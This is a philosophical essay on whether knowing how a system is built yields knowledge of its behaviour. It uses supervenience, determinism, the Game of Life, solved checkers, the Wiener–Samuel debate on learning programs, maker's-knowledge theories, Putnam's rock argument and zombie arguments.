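# Whether physical facts fix all causal facts, and what builders can know about what they build

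## The inference from construction to knowledge

Engineers, chemists and programmers assemble things from parts they understand, and people often conclude that the builders must know what those things will do. For example, a drug company knows the chemistry of its new compound, and somebody wrote every line of a program. The step from knowing how something was made to knowing what it will do is called the builder's inference. It is related to the old doctrine of maker's knowledge, which holds that people truly know only what they have made. The inference conflates two questions. The first is whether the physical facts about a system settle every fact that makes a difference to what happens. The second is whether someone who has those physical facts can work out what the system will do.

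Researchers currently argue about a version of the inference for artificial neural networks, which are programs that engineers train on examples instead of writing each instruction. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reject the claim that nobody knows how such networks work. They say we know the mechanism "because we designed and built them". By contrast, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes large language models, the networks behind chatbots, as a case of "creation without understanding", and *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that mathematics and code specify a network entirely while theory predicts rather little of its behaviour. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Guest and colleagues grant that all computing systems, even databases, will behave in ways that people cannot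 predict or control. Much of the dispute is over whether knowing how a network is constructed counts as "understanding" it if one cannot predict its behaviour.

### The argument and its gap

Written out, the builder's inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. We know every part of the system and how the parts are arranged.
2. We know the laws that the parts obey.
3. The parts, their arrangement and the laws fix what the system does.
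4. Therefore, we know what the system will do.

Even if (1), (2) and (3) are all true, (4) does not follow. Premises (1) and (2) are about what we know, while premise (3) is about how the world is. To reach (4), we also need the premise that anyone who knows some facts knows everything those facts fix.

A sudoku is a counterexample to the further premise that anyone who knows some facts also knows whatever those facts fix. In a properly set puzzle, the printed digits and the rules fix the digit in every empty square. A solver who knows the printed digits and the rules still has to work out the rest.

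The same difficulty arises in formal logic. In the standard model of knowledge and belief, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 work, an agent knows whatever is true in every situation compatible with what she knows. She therefore knows every logical consequence of her knowledge, including theorems that no one has yet proved. Logicians call this property logical omniscience and count it against the model. People's lack of omniscience is puzzling because each step in a proof or a sudoku may be trivial, so someone who misses the final answer must have missed a trivial step. But there are a great many steps, and people have limited time and memory.

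In a discussion of simulation in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1996) wrote that all correct reasoning only unfolds what its premises already contain, but "only God can make direct use of that fact". Designers usually know the mechanical, electrical or chemical laws of their components well, and the hard part is often predicting what an assembly of them will do. Simon's earlier paper *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) described a complex system as one in which inferring the whole from the parts and their laws of interaction is "not a trivial matter". A person could therefore consistently be a reductionist in principle and a holist in practice.

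The physicist Philip Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, drew the distinction for science as a whole. He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that this gives anyone the ability to start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. His example was superconductivity, the disappearance of electrical resistance in some materials at low temperatures. Physicists took thirty years to explain it after they had all the fundamental laws they needed, even though they had already observed the effect and so knew what they were trying to derive. Since they eventually succeeded, the case is evidence that such derivations are hard, but not that they are impossible.

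Knowing how something is built is still useful. Bridge engineers generally know what their bridges will do. Simon's explanation is that the behaviour people care about often depends on only a few properties of the parts, such as the tensile and compressive strength of a material, and hardly at all on the rest. Otherwise the safety of bridges might depend on getting the theory of elementary particles right. But an engineer who trusts a bridge relies on a calculation that somebody actually did, and on experience with other bridges. The calculation used knowledge of the materials, but that knowledge could not replace it. The calculation also covers only a limited range of conditions. In ordinary service a bridge is just a level surface for vehicles, and Simon notes that people learn about the physical properties of its materials when they overload it.

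### What the facts fix and what people can know

In premise (3), facts A "fix" facts B when B could not have been different unless A had been different. Philosophers say that B *supervenes* on A. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* borrows the philosopher Paul Teller's example of watches that leave an assembly line in exactly the same state and so all register the same time. One watch could not keep worse time than the others unless its works differed. This applies to any watch anyone might build that way, at least under the actual laws of physics, and not just to the watches that happen to exist. But watches that keep equally good time can have different works, as a quartz watch and a spring-driven one do.

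We can test whether a set of facts about an object fixes some other feature of it by asking whether a copy that shares those facts could still differ in that feature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* applies the test to a sculpture: if a copy with the same shape and material could differ in its aesthetic qualities, those qualities depend partly on something outside the object, perhaps its origin or historical context, and we have to add that to the set of facts. Similarly, the watch's works fix how fast its hands turn, but whether it shows the right time also depends on the time zone.

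*Determinism* is fixing across time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines the world as deterministic if, given the way things are at one time, the laws of nature fix the way things go thereafter. In a row of dominoes, for example, the spacing of the tiles and the first push fix which tiles fall and when, provided nothing interferes. If some events happen by chance, the present state fixes only how probable the various futures are, and premise (3) has to be weakened accordingly.

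Determinism and predictability are different, though people often confuse them, and a famous passage by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace encourages the confusion. Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and every position in nature at one instant. If it were also powerful enough to analyse all the data, nothing, past or future, would be uncertain to it. That second condition turns a claim about the world into a claim about prediction, and no finite predictor inside the world meets it. Predictability does not require determinism either, since a casino could forecast its yearly takings from roulette quite well even if every spin were pure chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, for human beings and other finite agents, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all".

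*Causal closure* is the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. When a lamp comes on, we can trace the event back through the current, the switch, the finger, the muscle and the nerves, and according to the thesis we never need anything nonphysical to find a sufficient cause. Closure and determinism are different claims. If ghosts moved objects according to strict laws of their own, the world might be deterministic, but it would not be causally closed.

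A fact is *causally important* for an outcome if some intervention that changes the fact would change the outcome or its probability. An *intervention* is a change to one variable that comes from outside and affects other things only through that variable. For example, a barometer's falling needle is an excellent sign of bad weather, but pushing the needle back up with a finger does nothing to the storm. The air pressure is therefore causally important for the storm, but the needle's position is not.

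A *physical description* states a system's parts, their arrangement and their states in the vocabulary of physics. The question about the world is whether a complete physical description fixes every causally important fact. The question about knowledge is whether someone who has that description can derive those facts in time to use them. Neither answer to the first question settles the second. If the description does fix the facts, people may still be unable to derive them in time, as with the sudoku. If it doesn't, people can still predict many things from regularities they have observed, without a complete description.

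### Three levels of description

"We know how it works" can mean several things, even for a pocket calculator. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of describing an information-processing system. The *task* is what the system computes and what for, which in this case is arithmetic. The *algorithm* is the procedure it follows and how it represents the numbers. The *physical implementation* is the hardware that carries out the procedure, whether transistors or brass gears.

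When a simple calculator divides 1 by 3 and multiplies the result by 3, the answer it shows depends on its procedure. If it keeps only the digits on its display, it shows 0.9999999. If it stores a few hidden digits and rounds at the end, it shows 1. The task is the same in both cases, so the task does not fix the procedure, and the same kind of chip could run either one. The circuits and their stored settings together fix the procedure, and the procedure and the keys pressed fix the answer. Someone who knew only the task would predict 1 and would sometimes be wrong. Someone who had only the wiring diagram could find the right answer, but only by tracing the signals or reconstructing the procedure from the circuits.

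The middle level of a chess program can decide the game. If the program looks only three moves ahead, an opponent who knows this can prepare a threat that lands on the fourth. Neither knowing that the program plays chess nor having access to its processor reveals this weakness. The knowledge that Guest and colleagues list for neural networks (their structure, what they are for, and the function their designers want them to approximate) belongs mostly to the bottom and top levels. A programmer writes the middle level of an ordinary chess program, whereas training produces the middle level of a neural network.

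### A world with one rule

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway published in 1970, is small enough to show fixing and knowing side by side. It takes place on an unlimited grid of square cells, each either live or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every step all the cells change together, by this rule:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive. Any other live cell dies.
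- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. Any other dead cell stays dead.

That is the whole physics of this world. Here is a pattern of five live cells (marked #) and what becomes of it in four steps:

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4

. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
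. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the topmost cell and the left-hand cell of the bottom row die because each has only one live neighbour, and two dead cells come alive because each has three. After four steps the original shape is back, one square further right and one square further down. The shape, which players call a glider, will keep moving this way for ever if nothing disturbs it.

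Cells only switch on and off without moving, and the rule contains no term for shapes or motion. Yet the rule and the starting pattern fix the glider's whole journey across an empty grid, so it could travel differently only if one of them were different. Once people have noticed the glider, they can also predict, without updating any cells, that after 400 steps it will be 100 squares along the diagonal.

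Still, someone had to notice the glider, and Richard Guy did in 1969, while Conway's group was following another five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino, by hand. The R-pentomino takes 1,103 steps to settle down and sends out six gliders on the way. Conway, who had chosen the rule himself, also conjectured that no finite pattern could grow without limit, and he offered fifty dollars to anyone who settled the matter by the end of 1970. That November a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Bill Gosper proved him wrong and won the money with a "gun" that emits a new glider every thirty steps forever.

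### Four ways for the inference to fail

In the Game of Life, premises (1) to (3) hold by definition, so only the derivation can go wrong. Builders of real systems face three more problems.

- *Nobody knows one of the laws.* Premise (2) is then false. Railway engineers of the 1840s saw axles snap under loads that the same axles had carried many times, because they did not yet understand how repeated loading weakens metal.

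- *Nobody has measured part of the state.* Premise (1) is false, even if the design drawings are perfect, because the drawings describe the intended object and the actual one may have a crack in it. In chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow quickly, an error too small for any instrument can spoil the forecast.

- *Something outside the system matters.* Premise (3) is false if it covers only the system's own parts. Simon describes an electric motor that drives the moving bed of a planing machine and reverses whenever a lug on the bed strikes a lever. The distance between the lugs sets the timing, so a complete account of the motor alone would not reveal when it will reverse. Widening the boundary helps, but it may have to go a long way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman stays outdoors because the light of Sirius catches her eye, and a month earlier that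 light was not yet in the solar system. To fix what she does, one would need the state of everything within a light-month. The philosopher Jenann Ismael adds that even a description of the whole world needs an "and nothing else" clause, to rule out any interfering factor that it omits.

- *Nobody can carry out the derivation.* All three premises are true and the conclusion is still false. The calculation may need an idea that no one has had, as superconductivity did, or more computing than anyone can afford; and for some classes of question no general method exists at all.

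Several of these problems can occur in one system. People designed every part of the early time-sharing computers, which served many users at once. But performance depended on what the users asked the computers to do, and designers had only fragments of theory for predicting it. Simon reports that most predictions were startlingly inaccurate. Designers made progress mainly by building the systems and seeing how they behaved.

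## What a maker knows about the thing made

The designers of early time-sharing computers had to run their machines to learn how they would perform, but they still knew much about the machines that no outsider did. The philosophers who first argued that making gives knowledge meant this kind of advantage, and their claims are more modest than the builder's inference.

### Hobbes, Vico and Floridi

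In 1656 the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes explained why geometers can prove their results while students of nature mostly cannot. In *Six Lessons to the Professors of the Mathematics*, he wrote that people can demonstrate truths about whatever they construct themselves, since they need only "deduce the consequences of [their] own operation". Someone who draws a circle by swinging a rod about one fixed end knows that every point on the edge is equally far from the centre, because the rod's length never changed, while someone who only looks at the finished figure cannot tell whether it is a perfect circle. Hobbes thought political philosophy was demonstrable too, because people make commonwealths. We did not make natural bodies, so we have to reason backwards from their effects and can show only what their causes may be.

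Hobbes's maker knows the cause of a thing, meaning how it came about, but still has to deduce its other properties, and the deduction can go wrong. A year earlier, Hobbes had published what he took to be a way of squaring the circle, which means using a compass and straightedge to construct a square with exactly the same area as the circle. He had drawn all the lines himself but was mistaken about what followed from them, and the mathematician John Wallis showed that the construction failed. Hobbes kept producing new attempts for decades. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that no such construction exists.

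In 1710, the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico made the idea into a general principle that the true and the made are interchangeable. Daboin, in *Vico on the Meaning and Nature of Scientific Cognition*, explains that "true" here means roughly "intelligible to its maker". Vico's model of a maker is God, who understands nature completely because he made it and contains all its elements, internal and external. People see nature only from outside. They come closest to understanding it through experiments, when they make something that resembles what nature does.

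Vico's maker knows every element of the thing made, a standard no engineer meets. Someone who assembles an electric motor has arranged its parts, but she has not made iron or magnetism. By Vico's principle, she fully understands only that arrangement.

Modern versions of the idea are often weaker than they sound. Esposito, in *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition*, recalls a message that the J. Craig Venter Institute wrote into the DNA of a bacterial cell with a synthetic genome: "What I cannot build, I cannot understand." The biologists took the line from the physicist Richard Feynman's blackboard. It makes building necessary for understanding, so it still allows someone to build a thing without understanding it. The builder's inference works only if building is sufficient.

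The most exact modern defence is the philosopher Luciano Floridi's *What a maker's knowledge could be* (2016). In one of its examples, Alice puts two spoonfuls of sugar in Bob's coffee. Bob can learn that the coffee is sweet by tasting it, and Carol can learn it from Bob. All three then have the same information, and Alice differs only in how she can justify it. She doesn't need to taste the coffee, because she sweetened it. Floridi calls such knowledge *ab anteriori*. It can't be gained by thought alone, as the truths of logic can, but it doesn't rest on observing the result either. If Alice moves a pawn on a distant board by remote control, she can know where the pawn is without seeing it.

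Alice knows the state she brought about and the plan behind it. Floridi stipulates that she succeeded, which rules out the case where she picked up the salt by mistake. He also chooses a system whose states are simple and fully under her control. Even then, she can know that she has moved her king's pawn two squares without knowing who will win the game, and that the coffee is sweet without knowing whether Bob will finish it.

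In *A defence of constructionism*, Floridi (2011) argued that to know a thing, an agent must build it and fit what she learns from building it into the right network of relations that account for it. He was arguing against a tradition that goes back to Plato and favours the user's knowledge over the maker's. In the *Republic*, the flute player tells the flute maker which flutes are good, because the player knows how they perform. Plato's example separates knowing how to build a thing from knowing how it behaves. A builder who infers that she knows how a thing behaves because she built it treats the two as the same.

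### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The best-known statement about what programmers know comes from notes the mathematician Ada Lovelace published in 1843 on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate any thing" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

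Lovelace's remark is compatible with a program doing something its programmer does not expect, though people often think otherwise. One can know how to order a calculation without knowing its result. While writing the notes, she told Babbage that she wanted an example of the Engine working something out "without having been worked out by human head and hands first". She chose the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many parts of mathematics. Her published table of operations has one division upside down, perhaps through a printer's error, so an engine that followed it exactly would have given the wrong numbers.

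Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote, because he often calculated too little to know what to expect, or calculated hastily. He might assume that the voltage at two points in a circuit was the same, forget the assumption, and be surprised by the result. Turing thought that people who deny that machines can surprise us wrongly assume that a mind presented with a fact immediately sees all its consequences, a mistake he considered especially common among philosophers and mathematicians.

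In his own example, Turing was surprised because he had been lazy, as he more or less admitted, and a few more minutes with the circuit diagram would have prevented the surprise. But this defends the builder's inference only if a more diligent programmer could always have worked out the answer beforehand. That is doubtful, because people run many programs precisely to get answers they cannot work out by hand.

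### Why nobody knows all the consequences

Hintikka's model of knowledge includes the assumption that Turing called false. The model makes every agent logically omniscient, so an agent who knows the premises of a proof also knows its conclusion, whether the proof takes one line or a billion.

Logicians have tried to repair the model. In 1975 Hintikka proposed that the situations an agent has to rule out should include "impossible" ones, which contain contradictions too subtle for her to notice. If she cannot rule out an impossible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, she can know the premises without knowing the conclusion. In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed separating an agent's explicit beliefs from her implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows from the explicit ones. If we apply the same distinction to knowledge, a builder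 who knows all the relevant facts implicitly knows what her machine will do. But that implicit knowledge doesn't help her if she has to decide now whether to switch the machine off.

A related puzzle, which Hintikka called the "scandal of deduction", is why proofs are worth having. As Floridi describes it, mathematical truths seem necessary and knowable without observation, so they also seem uninformative. But people plainly learn something from proofs, namely which conclusions their premises had already fixed.

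### Eighteen years of checkers

Checkers, or draughts, shows how large the gap can be. People made up all the rules, and a child can learn them in a few minutes. The rules also fix what happens if neither player ever makes a mistake: either one particular side can force a win, or the game is a draw. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, observed in the early 1960s that an omniscient being would find checkers as trivial as we find noughts and crosses, but that no human had yet worked out its complete theory. (Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.)

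*Checkers Is Solved* (2007), by Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta, showed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. The team ran computers on the problem almost continuously from 1989, using about 50 a day on average and more than 200 at peak times.

They worked backwards from finished games to calculate the correct result for every position with ten pieces or fewer. The resulting database contains 39 trillion positions, according to History of Information. They also worked forwards from the opening, searching for lines of play that led into the database. They did not have to examine every line, because proving that a player can avoid losing requires only one good answer to each move the opponent might make. According to IEEE Spectrum, Schaeffer needed to evaluate only about 10¹⁴ positions, or one in five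 million of the game's possible positions.

A person who checked one position every second, without sleeping, would need about three million years to check 10¹⁴ of them, so nobody who knew the rules in 1950 could have learned the result by working harder or more carefully. This does not show that checkers is computationally irreducible, because the team's shortcuts saved an enormous amount of work.

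Expert players had long suspected that the game was a draw, because so many of their own games ended that way. That was a good guess, but they had not derived it from the rules. Experience could also mislead them. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* reports that masters believed for 97 years that white would always win from a certain position, until Schaeffer's program Chinook refuted this in less than a second.

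### Wiener against Samuel

Long before Chinook, Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved with practice, and it became central to a dispute about whether machines can act in ways their makers don't understand. The program scored the positions it could reach by adding up weighted features, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. It also stored past positions and adjusted the weights based on results. In a made-up example of Wiener's, the weights on three such features might shift from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2, which would change the program's style of play even though nobody had rewritten it.

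Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, reported that game-playing programs could beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play. He concluded that such programs escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. He granted that people may be able to understand, sooner or later, the behaviour of any machine they can build, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A machine can finish its task long before anyone understands what it is doing, and criticism that comes after the damage is useless. Wiener compared this to a driver who sees the wall too late to brake. In another example, the owner of an automatic bottle factory sets it to maximise production and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier.

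Samuel replied in *Science* that September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, and unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's own or derive from them by rules the programmer specified. To think otherwise, in his view, one must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

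Samuel's claim is true if "put in" means only that the program and its inputs fixed the result, but false if it means that the programmer foresaw the result. Samuel supplied the list of features and the method for adjusting their weights. Together with the games played, including the opponents' moves, these fixed the program's final weights. But Samuel did not choose those weights or know them in advance. Wiener had no need to deny the claim in the first sense.

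Samuel's later explanation of why the program beat him helps Wiener's case. By 1964 it did so consistently, according to *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964). Samuel insisted that it used no information or technique beyond human reach, and that it won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. But a person who needs years to follow an analysis cannot check it during the game.

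Samuel lost to his own program, and Wiener argued that he should have had no difficulty in beating it if he had foreseen all its habits. This doesn't hold for every program, since I can foresee every move of a perfect noughts-and-crosses program and still never beat it. But Samuel's program was far from perfect. Its endgame was clumsy, and Wiener says Samuel managed to beat it after more instruction and practice. Someone who could foresee all the replies of such a player could search for a sequence of moves that exploits its mistakes. So the program's early run of victories is decent evidence that Samuel had not foreseen how it would play.

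Samuel had a stronger case about control. He could stop or rewrite the checkers program whenever he liked, even if it beat him. Wiener's argument applies only to machines whose mistakes do serious harm before anyone notices them, and the checkers program was not one of them. Two decades later, Samuel (1981) still held that Wiener's fears had been largely unjustified, and he complained of people who blame the computer for human failings. The bottle factory is an example of human failing, since the owner gave the wrong order, but it is still just as much of a problem for the owner.

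### What making does secure

Samuel still knew his program's parts and the procedure by which it scored a position, which its opponents did not, so he could work out the score of any position by hand. An outsider who sees only a program's behaviour may know much less. Turing described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried. Turing could have worked out any result from the program, though much more slowly than the machine.

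Makers also know what the thing is for, which lets them recognise a fault. If a checkers program starts giving its pieces away, its maker knows that something is wrong, whereas a stranger might wonder whether the program is playing to lose. But makers can know what a thing is for without knowing how well it works. Samuel was not a checkers expert, and American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* notes that experienced players pointed out his program's main weakness, its lack of any sustained strategy. These players were in the position of Plato's flute player. People who say that we understand neural networks because we built them are also relying mostly on knowledge of parts, procedure and purpose.

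Finally, someone who can build a thing once can usually build it again with a change. Samuel had two copies of his program play each other. One, Alpha, adjusted its weights as it played, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed for the whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took Alpha's weights and the contest started again. This let Samuel find out which weights played better without deducing the answer from the program. An observer with only a single finished machine cannot run this comparison.

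## Whether a system's physical state fixes all the facts about it

Samuel learned something by comparing two copies of his program because they differed in only one way. To ask what the physical facts fix, philosophers imagine copies that match in every physical respect. A perfect copy of a single object can still behave differently from the original if its surroundings are different. Many philosophers think that a perfect physical copy of the whole world could not differ from ours in any way, though others propose exceptions, mainly conscious experience.

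### Copying the whole world

The philosopher Alex Rosenberg gives a blunt version of the thesis in *The Disenchanted Naturalist's Guide to Reality* (2009), an essay for the National Humanities Center. He holds that the world consists of fermions and bosons, the two families of elementary particles, and that the facts about them fix all the other facts. He trusts physics this far because the success of its predictions and technology would be an inexplicable coincidence if physicists were wrong about what exists. This success is good evidence that the particles exist but weaker evidence that they fix everything else, since a theory could be right about particles and still leave something out.

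Barry Loewer states the thesis more carefully in *From Physics to Physicalism* (2001), using a formulation by Frank Jackson. It says that if someone copied every physical fact about our world and every law of physics, and added nothing except what necessarily comes with them, the result would match our world in every respect, including its clouds, prices and headaches. The condition about adding nothing rules out a world that has all our physics plus a ghost that never affects matter. That world would differ from ours, but the difference would not show that physics leaves out anything in *our* world. In 1983 David Lewis excluded such worlds by comparing only those that contain no basic kinds of property that ours lacks. He defined physicalism as the claim that no two of those worlds differ without differing physically.

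The word "physical" is also hard to define. If it refers to today's physics, the thesis is probably false, because today's physics is incomplete. If it refers to whatever the final theory contains, the thesis may be true by definition, since physicists might eventually count feelings among the basic properties. Loewer adopts David Papineau's requirement that none of the basic properties be mental. This gives the thesis some content, because it could then turn out to be false.

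Rosenberg takes the thesis to imply that nothing has a purpose and that brains contain no thoughts about anything. Loewer had already argued that such conclusions do not follow. Fundamental physics has no term for storms, just as the rule of the Game of Life has none for gliders, but particles make up storms, and storms cause floods. To rule out purposes, Rosenberg also has to show that no arrangement of particles could amount to one.

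The thesis also does not imply that people could ever derive the other facts. Loewer thinks that deriving them may require concepts that human beings cannot form. Some facts, such as the absence of ghosts, do not follow logically even from a complete list of particles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that nobody can deduce a general fact from particular facts, however many there are. The particular facts still fix the general ones, because two worlds cannot differ in a general fact without differing in some particular fact.

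### Two keys and two phones

Philosophers distinguish local from global supervenience. A feature supervenes *locally* on the physical facts if any two objects that are physically identical, considered apart from their surroundings, share that feature. It supervenes *globally* if any two worlds with the same overall pattern of physical properties have the same overall pattern of that feature. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the distinction with a dollar bill. The shapes on the paper supervene locally on the arrangement of the ink, but being a dollar does not, because it depends on who printed the paper and where. A counterfeit could therefore be physically identical to a dollar without being one. Jackson's and Lewis's formulations are global, whereas the builder's inference is usually local, because builders normally have a description of one device.

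Suppose a locksmith cuts two keys that match atom for atom and gives one each to Anna and Ben. The keys fit the lock on Anna's front door. They also fit Ben's until his landlord changed it this morning, so Anna can get in and Ben cannot. Swapping the keys would change nothing, but swapping the locks would let Ben in and keep Anna out. The locks therefore help determine what happens when Anna and Ben turn their keys, and a key's physical state does not fix which lock it will meet.

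In *The Origin of Forms and Qualities* (1666), the chemist Robert Boyle imagined the first locksmith making a lock and then a key. Once the key exists, the lock becomes something the key can open. When the smith makes other keys, the lock gains a power to resist them, yet it is still the same piece of iron in the same shape. Boyle concluded that we have to consider each body as part of a universe of other bodies that may act on it. Otherwise we would have to believe that the lock acquires new physical entities whenever somebody cuts another key.

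R. Cranston Paull and Theodore Sider described the logical form of this kind of case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Let P and Q be properties that an object can have on its own, and let an object have a third property, M, if and only if it has P and something else has Q. One world contains an object with P and another object with Q. A second world contains only an object with P. The two P-objects match in P and Q, but only the first has M. So M does not supervene locally on P and Q, although it does supervene globally, because the pattern of P and Q across a world determines which objects have M. If P is the shape of the key and Q the shape of the lock, M is the property of being able to open something that exists.

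Anna's and Ben's keys are still alike in an important way, since both would open any lock with pins of certain heights. Kaufman, in *Locks, Schlocks, and Poisoned Peas*, finds the same distinction in Boyle's treatment of gold, which dissolves in a mixture of acids called aqua regia. In a world without aqua regia, Boyle would deny that gold has the quality of being dissolvable in it, but he would agree that gold would dissolve if there were some. The structure of the gold or the key, together with the laws of physics, fixes what it would do under each condition, but which condition it encounters depends on the rest of the world.

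The same is true of software. Imagine two phones in exactly the same physical state, running the same program. The program sends a request to a server, a computer elsewhere, and carries out whatever command comes back. Both phones use the same address, but their networks direct it to different machines. One machine returns a command to show the weather, and the other returns a command to delete every photograph. An engineer who took the phones apart could work out what they would do for every possible reply, but not which reply was coming, because that depends on what somebody has stored on the server and may change tomorrow.

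Neither example refutes the global thesis, since a copy of the whole world would include the doors and the servers. But the thesis is of little use to builders. Taken literally, it covers only exact copies, so it allows two worlds that differ by one misplaced atom to differ in any other way, even in whether anyone is conscious. Builders need to know that most small or distant differences do not affect their device, and they must learn this from experience or from a theory of that kind of device.

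### Money, function and meaning

Like money, function and meaning can depend on history or surroundings. If a craftsman carves a flat stone to hold down paper, and a river wears another stone into exactly the same shape, only the first is *for* holding down paper. A note reading "Give Sam the keys" means one thing in an office where Sam is the caretaker and another where Sam is a visitor. Philosophers called content externalists hold that what a thought is about can also depend on things outside the thinker. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that the same brain activity might underlie seeing an object and hallucinating one, in which case the brain activity does not fix which is happening.

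A banknote's origin, one of these outside facts, has effects now only through physical traces such as ink, records and the forger's memories. If someone shakes a real note and a perfect counterfeit together in a bag, no cashier, vending machine or laboratory can then tell which is which. A bank that noticed the duplicate serial number would know that one note was false, but not which one. If no other trace of the notes' separate pasts survives anywhere, nothing that happens later can depend on which note is real.

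The Game of Life shows why a past that leaves no traces cannot affect the future. A single live cell on an otherwise empty grid dies at the next step, leaving the grid just as it would be if it had always been empty. The same rule applied to the same pattern then produces the same future. Loewer's argument for physicalism, by contrast, assumes laws under which the state of the world at any one time fixes its state at all earlier and later times. Under such laws, the note's origin would always leave traces, though perhaps only in scattered light and heat that nobody could collect.

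Surroundings can matter more directly, because they exist now. If everyone stopped accepting dollars tomorrow, a real dollar would buy nothing, even though its ink and history had not changed. What a dollar can buy therefore depends causally on people's willingness to accept it. But that willingness affects a sale only through some physical route, such as the movement of a cashier's hand. Similarly, the two phones behave identically until the replies reach them. So someone who knew a device's complete present state, and everything that would reach it from outside, could ignore its history when predicting what it will do. Engineers rarely know the complete state, and they often look up how many loads a beam has carried because they cannot see the cracks.

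### Whether a rock runs programs

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that the physical facts about a computer fix which program it is running, but only in a trivial sense, because every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind. One such program does nothing but alternate between two states, A and B, so that six steps give A B A B A B. During the same period, a rock warming in the sun passes through six different physical states, numbered 1 to 6. If "A" means being in state 1, 3 or 5, and "B" means being in state 2, 4 or 6, then the rock has also gone through A B A B A B. This method works for a sequence of any length, provided the rock never returns to exactly the same physical state.

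John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. He concluded that computation is something observers assign to an object and is not part of the object's physics.

The usual reply is that Putnam's labels match only what actually happened, whereas a device that really runs a program must also match what *would* have happened otherwise. If someone had pressed 7 instead of 5 on a calculator, it would have given a different, correct answer. We can't tell from Putnam's labels what the rock would have done if the program had started in B. How the calculator would respond to other buttons is as much a part of its physics as a key's ability to open a lock it is never used on.

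Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, quantifies a related difference. A system's score is the logarithm of the number of independent outputs it can produce, divided by the length of its description. A rock scores about zero because its responses to different inputs are almost entirely predictable from one another. The schoolbook method of multiplication takes about 800 bits to describe and covers 10²ⁿ pairs of *n*-digit numbers, so its score rises without limit as the numbers get longer.

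In 1996 the philosopher David Chalmers showed that requiring a system to respond correctly to conditions that never arise is not quite enough. An object containing a clock and a dial could meet this requirement for any simple program without inputs, because one can choose a new set of labels for each setting of the dial. Chalmers therefore also required separate parts of the program's state, such as its memory cells, to correspond to separate parts of the device. Hardly any rocks meet that standard for any interesting program.

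Some of what people say about computers still depends on more than their physics, just as whether a piece of paper is a dollar depends on more than the paper. Suppose a circuit's output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If a high voltage stands for 1, the circuit computes AND, since it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If a low voltage stands for 1, the same circuit computes OR, since it gives 1 when at least one input is 1. The circuit's physics fixes the output voltage for every pair of input voltages and is all anyone needs to predict it, but whether to call the circuit AND or OR depends on how people or other machines use the voltages.

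### Conscious experience

The physical facts about the rest of the world could settle whatever the state of a single key, phone or banknote left open. Chalmers argues that conscious experience is different. He asks us to imagine a *zombie*, a being that matches a conscious person atom for atom but has no experience. He thinks zombies are conceivable and therefore possible, though not under the actual laws of nature. If he is right, there could be a world physically identical to ours but without experience, and the global thesis would be false.

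According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone agrees that the actual laws rule out zombies, including followers of Descartes who think the mind is not physical. The disagreement is over which laws. Physicalists think the physical facts and the laws of physics are enough, while Chalmers thinks additional laws are needed to connect physical states with experiences. Loewer replies that being able to conceive of something is at most defeasible evidence that it is possible. Perhaps we cannot see how the physical facts imply the experiences.

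The idea that experience is something extra also leads to a dilemma. Suppose a woman touches a hot pan and pulls her hand away. If causal closure holds, her nerve signals and other physical events were sufficient to move the hand. The pain then seems to have had no physical effect, and her zombie twin would pull away too. The twin would also say "That hurt!", so even people's reports of pain would not depend on their pain. If instead the physical events alone would not have moved the hand and the pain was also needed, the movement had no sufficient physical cause and closure is false.

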